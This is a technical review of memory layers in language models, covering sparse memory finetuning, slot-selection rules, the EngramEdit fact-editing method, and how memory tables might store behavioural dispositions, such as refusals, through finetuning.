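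These results help show how much text a change to a row would affect. A row for a very common phrase is looked up in a great deal of text, but the gate usually suppresses it, while the row for a rare name contributes more strongly in the few texts that mention it. This describes rows after normal training. Training a row on new material changes e and therefore the key, so it can alter the gate as well as the content. Chen and colleagues found that the gates hardly moved when they stored the rows in a very coarse number format, but rounding errors are more or less random, unlike the changes made by training.

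### Released models with conditional memory

At least two models released in 2026 have such tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes one with 196 billion parameters in its Engram tables alongside a backbone of 552 billion. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 51 billion parameters in tables alongside a model of 125 billion. Both keep four parallel residual streams at each position and compute a separate gate for each. Most of the detailed figures below come from Chen and colleagues, and the last two rows follow from those figures.

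| | Layer of Lin and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selects the rows | a learned query | the last 2, 3 and 4 tokens | the last 2 and 3 tokens |
| Where it sits | layer 12 of 22 | blocks 2 and 15 of 40 | block 2 |
| Rows in total | 1 million | 768 million | 320 million |
| Numbers per row | 1,024 | 256 | 160 |
| Rows read per token | up to 128 | 48 | 16 |
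| Numbers read per token | up to 131,072 | 12,288 | 2,560 |

The released models have very large tables and read very little of them at a time. The small research model reads about ten times as many numbers per token as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from a table with less than 1% as many parameters.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next differ slightly from Engram as Cheng and colleagues first described it. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, that model leaves out the mixing of neighbouring positions because the gain did not justify the added complexity. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps that step but does not merge similar tokens before hashing. "Office is in" and "office is in" therefore share the rows for "is in" but have different rows for the full three tokens, so training on one phrase does not update the three-token rows of the other.

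### Writing a new fact

In a learned-query memory, training on a text can change only the values that the model reads while processing that text. In the toy layer, suppose that slot 1 held the value (0, 0) before the firm moved. The layer would then add (0, −0.14) to the residual stream, which would end at (1, 1.86), and the model would answer "Harbour". Raising the first entry of slot 1's value by one would raise the score of "Mill" by 0.73 × 1.76 = 1.29. The same change in slot 2 would raise it by 0.47. Slots 3 and 4 have no influence on the answer, so training on this sentence does not change them.

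Training every slot that a step reads is not selective enough in a real model. A single step can read from a thousand to a million slots, and some of these help with general abilities such as grammar. Lin and colleagues found that training all of them still damaged other abilities. Sparse memory finetuning therefore adds a selection step. While the model processes a batch, such as 64 rewordings of one fact, the program counts how often the model reads each slot. It then ranks the slots by a score, and training changes only the values of the top t, where t is 500 for single facts and 10,000 for paragraphs of documents. The keys, the query and gate matrices, all other layers and all other values stay frozen. The frozen slots still contribute to the model's output during training, so the chosen values are trained to work alongside them.

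The score is TF-IDF, which search engines have long used to find the words that are typical of a document. For slot i it is

score(i) = c(i)/C · log( (|B| + 1) / (b(i) + 1) ).

Here c(i) is the number of times the model reads slot i in the new batch, and C is the total number of reads across all slots in that batch. B is a collection of background batches of ordinary text, |B| is the number of batches in it, and b(i) is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot i at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 batches of general web text and counted the reads once in advance.

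With 1,000 background batches the logarithm takes these values:

| Background batches that read the slot | Logarithm |
|---|---|
| 0 | log(1001/1) = 6.9 |
| 9 | log(1001/10) = 4.6 |
| 1,000 | log(1001/1001) = 0 |

Suppose that while processing rewordings of "Our office is now in Mill Lane", the model reads one slot 300 times, a second 40 times and a third 30 times. If it also reads the first slot in all 1,000 background batches, that slot scores zero, however often the model reads it for the new text. If it reads the second slot in 9 background batches and the third in none, they score 40 × 4.6 = 184 and 30 × 6.9 = 207 respectively (before dividing by C). The third slot ranks highest, although the model reads it least for the new text.

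The rule protects only the slots that the model reads on the background text. If the background is ordinary web text, the rule doesn't protect abilities that depend on slots the model rarely reads on such text. The choice of background therefore affects what is preserved, and Lin and colleagues got more forgetting when they took the background from the trivia questions they were teaching.

The logarithm also ignores how heavily a background batch uses a slot. One stray read counts for as much as ten thousand. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, tried a second rule that compares shares of reads:

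score(i) = p(i) · log( p(i) / r(i) ),

where p(i) is the slot's share of all reads in the new batch and r(i) its share of all reads in the background. (They add small constants so that no share is exactly zero.) Added up over all slots, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and they call it the KL rule. Suppose that a slot takes 500 of the 500,000 reads in a new batch and about 5 of 500,000 in every background batch. TF-IDF gives it zero, because every background batch reads it. The KL rule gives it 0.001 × log(100), about 0.0046, because the new text uses it a hundred times as heavily as ordinary text does. In their comparison, which used a model of half a billion weights and 2,000 chat examples as background, each rule did better on one of the two measures of forgetting.

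Gupta and colleagues added memory layers to a released model that had none. They compared replacing the feed-forward layer with adding the memory beside it. In the second case, they at first multiplied the memory by 0.01 so that it hardly disturbed the model. New keys and values are random numbers, so before any sparse training they trained the whole memory on 50,000 chat replies, with the rest of the model frozen. A memory added this way therefore begins sparse training with whatever those replies taught it, including ways of replying.

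### When a written change comes back

Lin and colleagues point out that an update can help the model answer a question only if the model reads at least one slot that it also read on the training text and that the method allowed to change. The keys and query matrices are frozen, so the update has to use slots that existing queries already reach. Rewording the fact in many ways helps to find them, because slots that the model reads for every rewording probably depend on the meaning rather than the wording. All the rewordings of a trivia fact typically shared between 100 and 500 slots with the question about it. On some facts, changing 25 was enough.

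Hashed tables don't help with rewording in this way. "Our office is in" and "Which street are you on?" end in different tokens, so the model reads different rows where the answer begins. A row for "office is in" can supply "Mill" after the first phrase but not after the second, unless later layers make the connection or the trainer also writes the fact at other n-grams. The firm's name would be a better place for the fact, because it can occur in both phrasings. But the model also reads the row for "office is in" in every other text that contains those tokens, including texts about other people's offices, and then only the gate can keep "Mill" out.

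Lin and colleagues first used AdamW, the usual training algorithm, but got less forgetting with plain gradient descent. They note that AdamW's momentum, weight decay and adaptive step sizes can interact badly with sparse updates. Momentum, for example, can keep changing a slot after the batch that selected it.

Each update changes few slots, but many updates together can change a large share of them. In the setup of Gupta and colleagues, a training step changes at most 512 of the 16,384 slots in each memory layer, about 3 per cent, but every slot is eligible at some step of the run. In the trivia experiment of Lin and colleagues, a thousand facts at 500 slots each could in principle change half the table. The number of slots actually changed depends on how often updates select the same ones, and a slot selected for many different texts can end up storing a mixture of what was learned from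 all of them.

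## What memory layers have been shown to store

The formulas don't limit what a value vector can represent, so finding out what the tables hold requires testing models that have them. A table first gets its contents during pretraining, when the whole model learns to continue an enormous amount of ordinary text. Later training can change selected slots. Researchers have tested the results of both stages, but nearly always with questions that have a short correct answer.

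### Facts, common sense and code

Berges and colleagues compared models with memory layers to ordinary models of the same base size. In the largest comparison, each model had 8 billion base weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, and the memory model also had a table of 16 million slots.

| Test | Subject | Ordinary model | With memory layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | facts | 63.6 | 68.2 |
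| Natural Questions | facts | 25.2 | 27.1 |
| MMLU | academic and professional knowledge | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| HellaSwag | common sense about everyday events | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| PIQA | common sense about physical objects | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| HumanEval | short programs | 29.9 | 31.7 |
| MBPP | short programs | 44.2 | 42.2 |

Scores on TriviaQA and MMLU rose the most, while common sense scores barely changed. In coding, the memory model solved three more of HumanEval's 164 problems but about ten fewer of MBPP's 500. These results don't support Berges and colleagues' claim that memory layers significantly improve coding on both tests.

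The advantage on MMLU shrank from nearly nine points after 200 billion training tokens to 3.4 after a trillion. Berges and colleagues take this as a sign that a memory helps a model learn facts faster.

The leaning towards facts is clearer in a smaller model. With 1.3 billion weights, it scored 33 on TriviaQA without memory and 62 with a table of 64 million slots. Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model trained with ten times the computation, scored 64, so the table closed about 94 per cent of the gap. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it closed about 59 per cent.

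Memory layers can't fully replace feed-forward layers. The memory layers in a model share one table, so replacing more feed-forward layers removes ordinary weights without enlarging the table. In a small model, the loss on ordinary text was 2.11 with one memory layer, 2.06 with the best arrangement of three, and 2.11 again with six. The loss on trivia answers was 8.34 with one memory layer, 7.20 with three and 7.73 with six, so the model with six still predicted trivia answers better than the model with one. The replaced feed-forward layers had evidently helped with text in general in a way the table didn't. Berges and colleagues conclude that a model needs both kinds of layer, but they did not determine which abilities had suffered.

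### Engram's gains beyond facts

The memory model in that comparison had far more weights than its baseline, so its greater knowledge is unsurprising. Cheng and colleagues made a stricter comparison between Engram and a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many alternative blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. For the Engram model, they cut the selectable experts in each layer from 72 to 55 and used the freed weights for a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used the same number per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

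The Engram model did better on every knowledge and reasoning test, but it gained less on factual recall than on several reasoning tests. Its score rose by 5.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 2.4 on the competition problems in MATH and by 3.0 on HumanEval. It rose by only 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which both test factual recall. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 3.4 points on MMLU, but the detailed results show 3.0, from 57.4 to 60.4. The 3.4 figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

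Experts can also hold facts, and both models had the same total number of weights, so replacing some experts with a table needn't add much trivia knowledge, even if the table stores facts. The gain in reasoning could mean that the table stores something the model uses in reasoning, or that it frees capacity for reasoning in the rest of the model.

Cheng and colleagues tested what the table contributes by suppressing everything it retrieved in the finished model. The model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its score on factual benchmarks, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, it kept 81 to 93 per cent. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

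The test doesn't quite support that conclusion. Without the table, the later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training, so some of the damage may not come from lost facts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, so they don't interpret the mixed tasks in between, which include the reasoning tests at issue. It is also possible that the table lets the model recognise a name while the backbone stores facts about the person. A model that no longer recognised "Princess of Wales" as part of a particular woman's title would fail a question about her even if everything else it knew about her were intact.

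Another analysis in the paper makes this plausible. It reproduces an earlier study of how an ordinary model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vector at "Wales" represents the country after two layers, the title after four or five, and Diana after six. A table with a row for "Princess of Wales" can supply part of this information at the second layer.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by applying the model's final output matrix to the residual stream after each block, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The Engram models came close to their final prediction in earlier blocks than the baseline did, and the gap was largest in the early blocks. They also measured how similarly the two models' layers arrange the same inputs, and found that the Engram model's fifth layer matched roughly the baseline's twelfth. These inputs were the last tokens of names, so the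 result shows that a table speeds up the recognition of names, but not how much that helps with a mathematics problem.

Their tests on long texts bear more directly on reasoning. After extra training on texts of 32,768 tokens, both models had to find several items planted in a long text, or follow a variable through a chain of assignments. An Engram checkpoint with the same pretraining loss as the baseline scored 97.0 against the baseline's 84.2 on the first task and 87.2 against 77.0 on the second. The items appear only in the test text, and the model selects table rows using two or three neighbouring tokens, so the table can't have held the answers. The gain must come from the rest of the model working better. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to attention, which no longer has to use capacity to combine neighbouring words.

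The results of splitting weights between the experts and the table in different proportions also suggest that the two serve different functions. The best results came with 20 to 25 per cent of the spare weights in the table. Putting about 60 per cent there gave roughly the same loss as having no table, and moving still more made the model worse.

On balance, the evidence favours the view that the table frees the backbone to reason, but some rows could hold material that helps with reasoning. For example, a row for the phrase "the square root of" could help with algebra, though nobody has switched off such rows separately to check. The rows are less likely to hold a complete method of solving problems, because the model picks rows by a few adjacent tokens and the steps of a solution depend on much more than that.

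The gates indicate what the table responds to. Cheng and colleagues show strong gates at the ends of "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and the Chinese for "Four Great Inventions", but also at "By the way", which isn't a fact. These examples are selective, because they chose the gates, out of eight per token, that best fitted this pattern. Still, pretraining apparently fills the table with word sequences that recur in text, including turns of phrase.

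### Trivia, documents and medical exams

Pretraining changes the whole model at once, so it can't show what a memory table can learn on its own. Sparse memory finetuning can, because it freezes everything else. Lin and colleagues reported that Natural Questions scores fell by 11 per cent with this method, 71 per cent with LoRA and 89 per cent with full finetuning, but the scores were low to begin with. The ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 when training had barely changed it, and the memory model started somewhat higher. Lin and colleagues measured mathematics by the loss on worked answers, because a model of this size solves few such problems. The ranking of the methods is clear, but the experiment is weak evidence of how much a capable assistant would forget.

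Lin and colleagues also looked at where a fact is stored, defining its core set as the slots that its rewordings share with the question about it. For the statement that the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin received a four-year ban over a drugs test, the core set had 477 slots, but training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. For the golfer Walter Hagen's win at the British Open, the core set had 193 slots, and 100 had to be trained. The slots chosen for training often clustered around the ends of names, which fits the idea that a model looks up facts about someone once it has read their name.

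In a second experiment, they trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, one per training step, and then asked 100 questions about them. An automatic procedure wrote varied study material from each passage. With this material, LoRA and full fine-tuning learned much better than they had from single facts. Sparse memory finetuning learned as well as they did and forgot much less.

Its results on medical exams are more modest. Gupta and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions.

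| Method | Medical exam accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

Sparse memory finetuning gained 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning, but it forgot far less. That result came from one of six variants, which kept the original feed-forward layers and used the KL rule to pick slots. The same design with the TF-IDF rule gained 0.2 points. Another variant gained 3.4 but lost more than three points on TriviaQA. Replacing the feed-forward layers, as Lin and colleagues did, gained about one point and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 26 per cent. Replacement may have worked for Lin and colleagues because they pretrained their model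 with its memory in place.

It is unclear why perplexity fell slightly below that of the untrained model. Gupta and colleagues note that they did not separate the effect of the earlier training on chat replies from the effect of sparse updates. In a similar earlier study (Goyal and colleagues), the same four researchers taught the model trivia and document questions and checked what it retained. That study is weaker evidence because HellaSwag is given as the task to be learned in the method section but TriviaQA is given in the evaluation section, and the results appear only as curves.

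### Correcting a fact in a hashed table

Different phrasings of a fact lead to different rows in a hashed table, so EngramEdit, a method by Cai and colleagues, computes a single change for many phrasings at once.

Suppose that it has to move the firm's office to Mill Lane. The program first asks the model itself to rephrase the request, with varied words just before the firm's name. For every phrasing it takes the point where the name ends, and looks for one vector that, when added to the memory's contribution there, makes the model answer "Mill Lane" across all of them. During this search no weight changes. The program then spreads the required vector over the rows that the phrasings read. Call the required change b, and let u_j be the change to row j and A_pj be 1 if phrasing p reads row j and 0 if it doesn't. EngramEdit chooses the changes that minimise

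Σ_p ‖ Σ_j A_pj u_j − b ‖² + Σ_j λ_j ‖u_j‖².

The first term is small when the changes in the rows add up to b for every phrasing. The second term penalises large changes, and λ_j is greater for short or frequent n-grams because unrelated texts are more likely to contain them. When the program edits many facts together, each fact has its own b, and a row that several facts share gets a single change that compromises between them.

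For example, a single phrasing might read two rows, with a required change b of 1. One row belongs to a common pair of tokens and has λ = 1, and the other belongs to a rare sequence of three tokens and has λ = 0.1. The best solution changes the common row by 0.08 and the rare row by 0.83. Together they supply about 0.92 of the required change, most of it from the rare row.

Cai and colleagues tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model that adds up the rows it reads but lacks Engram's gate. They made 2,000 edits each from CounterFact, a collection of false statements for the model to adopt, and ZsRE, a collection of factual questions. The middle column shows a comparison in which they trained the rows at the end of the subject directly on the edit prompts.

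| Success rate (%) | Before editing | Rows trained directly | EngramEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, edited prompts | 9.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| CounterFact, new paraphrases | 11.2 | 59.1 | 97.0 |
| CounterFact, unrelated facts | 86.8 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| ZsRE, edited prompts | 36.9 | 66.9 | 97.3 |
| ZsRE, new paraphrases | 36.5 | 56.5 | 93.7 |
| ZsRE, unrelated facts | 41.6 | 36.9 | 38.3 |

Plain training of the rows was enough to make the model repeat a CounterFact edit, but the edit carried over to only 59 per cent of new paraphrases. Most of EngramEdit's advantage comes from covering more n-grams. For about 2 per cent of paraphrases, the model reads none of the rows changed for the fact, and these account for half of the paraphrase failures.

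A model can also use an edited fact as a step in a longer chain of reasoning. If Alex has changed employers, the model should give a different answer when asked which city his employer's head office is in. Cai and colleagues edited the facts behind 3,000 questions of this sort. When the model had to answer at once, EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. When the model could reason step by step in writing, EngramEdit's accuracy was nearly three times that of the best rival method. Their explanation is that the model writes down the intermediate name and then reads the rows for it, so it can use the new fact in the next step. By the same reasoning, a model may not use a fact in a hashed table if the name never appears in the text.

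The paper also reports a switch-off test, which is cleaner than Engram's because it restored the original rows instead of removing the memory. Restoring only the rows for one fact removed its new answer almost as completely as undoing every edit. Restoring the same number of other edited rows made no difference. This is good evidence that the new answers depend on the changed rows.

After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks. The largest loss was on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

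### A sentence learned without its subject

The 97 per cent success rate on paraphrases came from a procedure that seeks out other phrasings. In *Writability and the Pathway*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained memory modules without such a procedure. They attached new, untrained modules to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained them on 50 sentences about invented things, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". They used one sentence per fact, changed only the rows that these sentences read, and left the shared matrices that turn rows into keys and values unchanged.

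The model completed all 50 sentences correctly. When the same facts were put as questions that the training had not included, the right answer appeared somewhere in 5.3 per cent of the replies. None of the replies consisted of the answer alone, but the questions didn't ask for a bare answer, so the strict score means little. The model seems to have done badly on the questions because its modules read rows that training had not changed. A check of the row numbers showed that all 24 rows each module read at the last token of a trained sentence's opening had been changed in training, but none of those read at the last token of a question had been.

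When the trainers also let the shared matrices change, 28.7 per cent of the replies contained the right answer. Training these matrices no longer counts as a local write, since they act on every row, and the model's predictions on unrelated text shifted almost six times as much.

The model's behaviour on subjects absent from its training is more revealing about the difference between facts and dispositions. Gao and colleagues gave the model the same kinds of sentence openings about 50 more invented subjects, which they had left out of the training. With only the rows changed, 68.7 per cent of the completions contained an answer that belonged to a trained subject. For instance, the model might complete a sentence about the founding of an unknown town with a year it had learned for Altherion. The text before the answer ends in the same few words whether or not the model was trained on the subject,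 so the model reads the same rows at that point.

By the definition of a fact used earlier, a model hasn't learned a triple if it gives the object for the wrong subjects and seldom gives it when the question is reworded. The training produced something closer to a narrow habit of putting one of certain years after "was founded in the year". The trainers meant to teach only facts, and every sentence they used was a plain statement.

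The setting exaggerates the effect. The modules were new, so their gates had not learned from ordinary text when to stay closed, and the training data had no examples in which a familiar phrase needed a different answer. EngramEdit, which limits changes to common n-grams, kept the score on CounterFact's unrelated facts within two points of its level before editing.

Gao and colleagues also report earlier attempts to write into the tables of the two large released models. On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next they took 132 prompts, and for each one trained the rows until a chosen token became the most probable next one, then restored the rows. This worked for all 132 prompts, though 39 of the tokens were already the most probable before training. One of the others had started at about rank 2,000. In a separate case they changed 80 rows, and the model's continuation of "The chemical symbol for gold is" went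 from a remark about Latin to one that began with "Au". Each test targeted a single token on one prompt, so the results show that trained tables can be written to locally, but not how many such changes a table could hold together.

The results on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were poor. Of six attempts, one moved a new token to the top and another moved a token off the top. Gao and colleagues used a cruder search method on this model because their gradient computation had returned zeros, and they suspect faults in their own code. The results therefore don't show that DeepSeek's table resists writing.

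### What the tests measured

Five of these studies wrote something into a memory after pretraining and then tested the model. They measured largely similar things.

| Study | What it wrote in | Tests of learning | Tests of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 trivia facts; 1,824 Wikipedia passages | trivia questions; questions on the passages | other factual questions, common sense, loss on school mathematics |
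| Goyal and colleagues | trivia facts; documents | questions on both | other factual questions, loss on school mathematics |
| Gupta and colleagues | 60,000 medical exam questions | medical exam questions | trivia, prediction of Wikipedia text |
| Cai and colleagues | up to 5,000 changed facts in sequence | edited prompts, paraphrases, questions that chain facts | unrelated facts, six general tasks, fluency and consistency of text |
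| Gao and colleagues | 50 invented facts; single tokens in large models | trained sentences, questions, next token | unknown subjects, prediction of Wikipedia text |

None of the five studies tested whether tone, refusals, persona or the pursuit of a goal could be written in or preserved. Gupta and colleagues say that instruction following might degrade differently from the two abilities they checked. Their memory was first trained on chat replies, so they could have looked at how the model replied. But they scored the exam by comparing the probabilities of the four options, which doesn't show how the model would talk to a patient.

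Fluency is the closest measure of writing style in these studies. On CounterFact, the fluency score conventionally falls when a model's text becomes more repetitive. It was 544 before editing and 565 after EngramEdit. When Cai and colleagues instead trained the rows read at every token of the edit prompts, it fell to 497. Those prompts contained only facts, yet the model's prose changed. This was probably the kind of damage a clumsy update does anywhere in a model, but it shows that changing only the table can affect how a model writes.

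In the same line of work, Wu's training on word inflection comes closest to writing in a skill. Correct inflection requires a rule that applies to words the model hasn't practised, and the table did worse at this than LoRA. The results also bear on manner, though Wu hadn't set out to test it. With LoRA, the habit of giving one-word answers seems to have spread to mathematics, but with the table alone the mathematics score hardly fell, so the habit seems to have stayed mostly within inflection. This comparison rests on 128 problems.

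According to Gao and colleagues, Li's *User as Engram* writes a user's facts by using gradients to jointly train all the rows that those facts trigger. They also report that Hou and Wang adapt a model to a specialised domain by training its memory along with the matrices and gates that read it. Documents in a domain such as law have their own style as well as their own facts, so training on them would presumably reward the memory for storing both.

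Lin and colleagues also mention learning a user's preference from a single message as a reason for wanting small, safe updates, but they test their method on trivia. If an operator wrote a user's preference for short replies into a memory table, a trivia test couldn't show whether the replies had become shorter. That would require counting the words in replies to that user and in replies to everyone else.

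## Three ways a memory could carry a disposition

None of those five studies looked for a disposition in a table, but the lookup equations allow three ways a table could store one. Training could shift most slots in the same direction, so that the model writes more curtly whatever the subject. It could put a habit into slots that the model reads in only one kind of situation. Or it could store a plain statement, such as "this assistant keeps its answers short", for the rest of the model to act on. The derivations below are inferences from the published formulas, not results reported in the papers on memory layers, and what a table could do may differ from what training usually does.

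### A common push

In the learned-query layer, the sum before the gate is y = Σ sᵢvᵢ, and the weights sᵢ of the selected slots add up to 1. If an update adds the same vector v to every value in the table, the sum becomes

Σ sᵢ(vᵢ + v) = Σ sᵢvᵢ + v Σ sᵢ = y + v.

If an update adds the same vector v to the value in every slot, the layer's weighted sum shifts by v for every token of every text, whichever slots the query selects. If the update changes only some slots, the sum shifts by v times the total weight on those slots. For example, if the layer reads four slots with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the update changed the first and third, the sum shifts by (0.4 + 0.2)v = 0.6v. Changed slots that the query doesn't select contribute nothing.

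This matters for behaviour because researchers have found steering directions in ordinary models, which are vectors that change a broad feature of behaviour when added to the residual stream. If every value in a table contained such a vector, the table would add it at every position.

The gate makes the shift depend on the context. Write g(x) for silu(W_g x). The layer's output then changes by

W_o(v ⊙ g(x)),

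so each entry of v passes through its own gate. Take v = (1, 0), and let W_o change nothing. In the toy example about the office, the gate was (1.76, −0.27), and the push comes out as (1.76, 0). In a context where W_g x is (−3, 2), the first gate is −0.14, and the push almost vanishes and changes sign. A trait that training wrote in this way would be strong in some conversations and faint in others. It would be nearly constant only if it went through entries whose gates are open almost everywhere, and nobody has published a count of such entries. Goyal and colleagues write the layer in a simpler form, with a single factor α in front of the whole sum. There the shift is αv, so it always has the same direction.

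The layer of Lin and colleagues is also limited by the size of its values. They have 1,024 entries and the residual stream has 2,048, so W_o can only move the stream within a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions. The memory could reproduce only the part of a steering direction that lies in that subspace.

Berges and colleagues tried adding a "softmax sink", one fixed slot that the layer reads for every token along with the best matches. Changing that slot's value would have been a very easy way to push the output in the same direction for every token, in proportion to the slot's weight. They left the sink out because it slowed training and its gains were not consistent in larger models.

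Hashed tables differ from one another in this respect. LongCat-Flash-Lite, the model that Cai and colleagues edited, has no gate. At each position it averages twelve vectors from its tables with the token's own embedding, and it passes the average to the first block. If all twelve vectors moved by the same amount w, the average would move by 12/13 of w, whatever the context. In Engram, a change to the rows also changes the gate, from α to α′. If the change adds w to the retrieved value v, the output shifts by

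α′(v + w) − αv = α′w + (α′ − α)v.

The first term is the common push. The second strengthens or weakens whatever the row already contributed, which would look more like damage than like a trait. The push would also vary in strength. If the gates stayed near the levels that Chen and colleagues recorded in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the push would be about six times as strong at the end of a rare title as at the word "The".

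### How ordinary training could create one

Nobody has to add a vector by hand. Under plain gradient descent, which Lin and colleagues used, one training step changes the value of a selected slot by

Δvᵢ = −η Σ sᵢ(p) · g(x_p) ⊙ (W_oᵀ δ_p), with p running over the token positions in the batch.

Here η is the learning rate, sᵢ(p) is the weight of slot i at position p, and δ_p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The vector −δ_p points in the direction that would make the next token more probable. Suppose the firm trains its assistant on fifty notices, all written in the same brusque style. The directions at different positions then share a part that favours brusque wording, and each also has a part that depends on the subject of the notice.

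A slot that several notices use receives updates from both their subjects and their tone. Three notices might change its two entries by (3, 1), (−2, 1) and (−1, 1), where the first number comes from the subject and the second from the tone. These add up to (0, 3), so the subjects cancel and the tone accumulates. A slot that only one notice uses keeps that notice's fact and a little of the tone. Although the trainer chose the notices for their facts, the loss rewards the model for predicting every word, including those that convey only tone.

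### What sparse updates prevent

Sparse memory finetuning hinders a common push, mainly because it chooses which slots to update by TF-IDF score. A slot that the model reads in every background batch scores zero, so the method skips the slots that would spread a change most widely.

The number of protected slots depends on the size of the background batches, because a slot counts as used in a batch if it is read even once. In a layer that reads 128 slots per token, a batch of 64 texts with 64 tokens each produces about 524,000 reads. With 512 tokens each, the batch produces about 4.2 million reads, an average of four per slot in the table. Larger background batches therefore leave fewer slots with a high score.

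The limit on how many slots can be updated per step also slows a broad change. At 500 slots per step, updating every slot in a table of a million takes at least 2,000 steps, and more if some slots are updated more than once. This limit is less restrictive than it looks, for two reasons.

First, an update can produce a common push without changing every slot. If it added v to a random half of the slots, and a head spread its weight evenly over 32 slots, the changed ones would receive about half the weight in nearly every context, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The model would get a fairly steady push of 0.5v, and training could double v to compensate. The trivia run of Lin and colleagues was long enough to change half the table. Second, when they trained on documents, they let each step update up to 10,000 slots. At that rate, 100 steps could cover the table, and the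 run had 1,824.

The choice of slots is therefore the more important barrier, because a larger update can't make up for poor coverage. If the changed slots get only 2 per cent of the weight in ordinary conversation, the update has to be fifty times as large to have its full effect there. In the few contexts where those slots get all the weight, it would then be fifty times too strong, and the model would probably write nonsense.

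Other selection rules protect less. Goyal and colleagues compare a slot's share of reads in the new batch with its share in the background, as Gupta and colleagues do, but they estimate the background share by counting batches instead of reads:

r(i) = (b(i) + 1) / Σ (b(j) + 1), with j running over all slots.

This count ignores how heavily a batch uses a slot, so the formula underestimates the background use of the busiest slots. Suppose a table has 10,000 slots and the average slot appears in 19 of 200 background batches. The sum is 200,000, and even a slot that appears in every batch gets a background share of only 0.1 per cent. If that slot takes 1 per cent of the reads in any text, its score is 0.01 × log(10), about 0.023, although the new text uses it no more than ordinary text does. This rule could well pick the general-purpose slots that TF-IDF excludes. Goyal and colleagues saw slightly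 more forgetting with it than with TF-IDF when they taught trivia, although they explain this differently. On document questions, their rule was more stable than TF-IDF.

The selection rule also applies only once sparse training begins. Before that point, Goyal and colleagues, like Gupta and colleagues, prepared a newly added memory on chat data, which could give the whole table a common manner.

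### Slots that the model uses mainly in chat

A model may have slots that it reads mostly when it writes as an assistant, for example when it begins a reply or apologises. Web pages contain few such passages, so TF-IDF with web text as the background would score these slots as specific to the new text.

In the following invented case, the firm trains on a batch of chat replies that mention its new address. Every chat batch reads the first two slots, and none reads the third. The scores leave out the division by C, which is the same for all slots.

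| Where the model mostly reads the slot | Reads in the new batch | Web batches that read it, out of 1,000 | Score, web background | Score, chat background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at commas and full stops | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| where an assistant's reply begins | 400 | 30 | 1,390 | 0 |
| at the firm's name | 60 | 0 | 415 | 415 |

With web text as background, the slot for beginning a reply gets more than three times the score of the slot for the firm's name. The update would change the reply slot first, which would affect how the assistant opens its replies on any subject. With chat as background, the rule would not update that slot. Lin and colleagues could not have seen this in their trivia and document experiments, because they trained on statements and passages and tested for short answers.

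When they took the background from Natural Questions instead of web text, the model kept its performance on that test about equally well. They add that preserving it fully might require giving more weight to slots that the model uses on even one of the questions. Their reason applies more strongly to dispositions that show up rarely. Suppose the model reads a slot only when it refuses a dangerous request, and one background batch in a thousand contains such a request. The logarithm is then log(1001/2) = 6.2, 90 per cent of the maximum, so the slot is almost unprotected. Using ordinary chat as the background would hardly help, because dangerous requests are rare there too. A developer who wants to protect refusals would have to put dangerous requests into every background batch, and do something similar for each disposition worth keeping.

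### A habit behind a cue

A narrow habit can be stored in only part of the table, in slots that the model reads in one kind of context and rarely elsewhere. One example is the assistant that is short with people who ask the same thing twice. By the twelfth block of the small research model, attention has had many chances to compare a question with earlier ones, so the residual stream may well encode the repetition. Suppose the memory layer then assigns half of its weight to a particular group of slots for repeated questions, but only 1 per cent for other messages. Adding a vector v to the value in each of those slots would shift the weighted sum by 0.5v for repeated questions and by 0.01v for other messages.

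The keys and the query matrix stay frozen, so this works only for situations that existing queries already distinguish. Rewordings of one fact share slots, but it is unknown whether a shared situation, such as a customer asking again, makes messages about different subjects share slots too.

If memory layers can store habits, TF-IDF would help write them, because it can select slots for a habit with a rare cue as well as for a fact such as an address. Its scores don't depend on what the selected slots will hold.

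In a hashed table, the cue has to be a phrase. An assistant could learn to mention the director after "delivery date" because those tokens always lead to the same rows. No phrase marks a question as repeated, so no row corresponds to that situation, and only the gate could respond to it. Verbal habits fit best, such as adding a slogan after "Kind regards". Cheng and colleagues found that an Engram model already opens its gates for similar set phrases.

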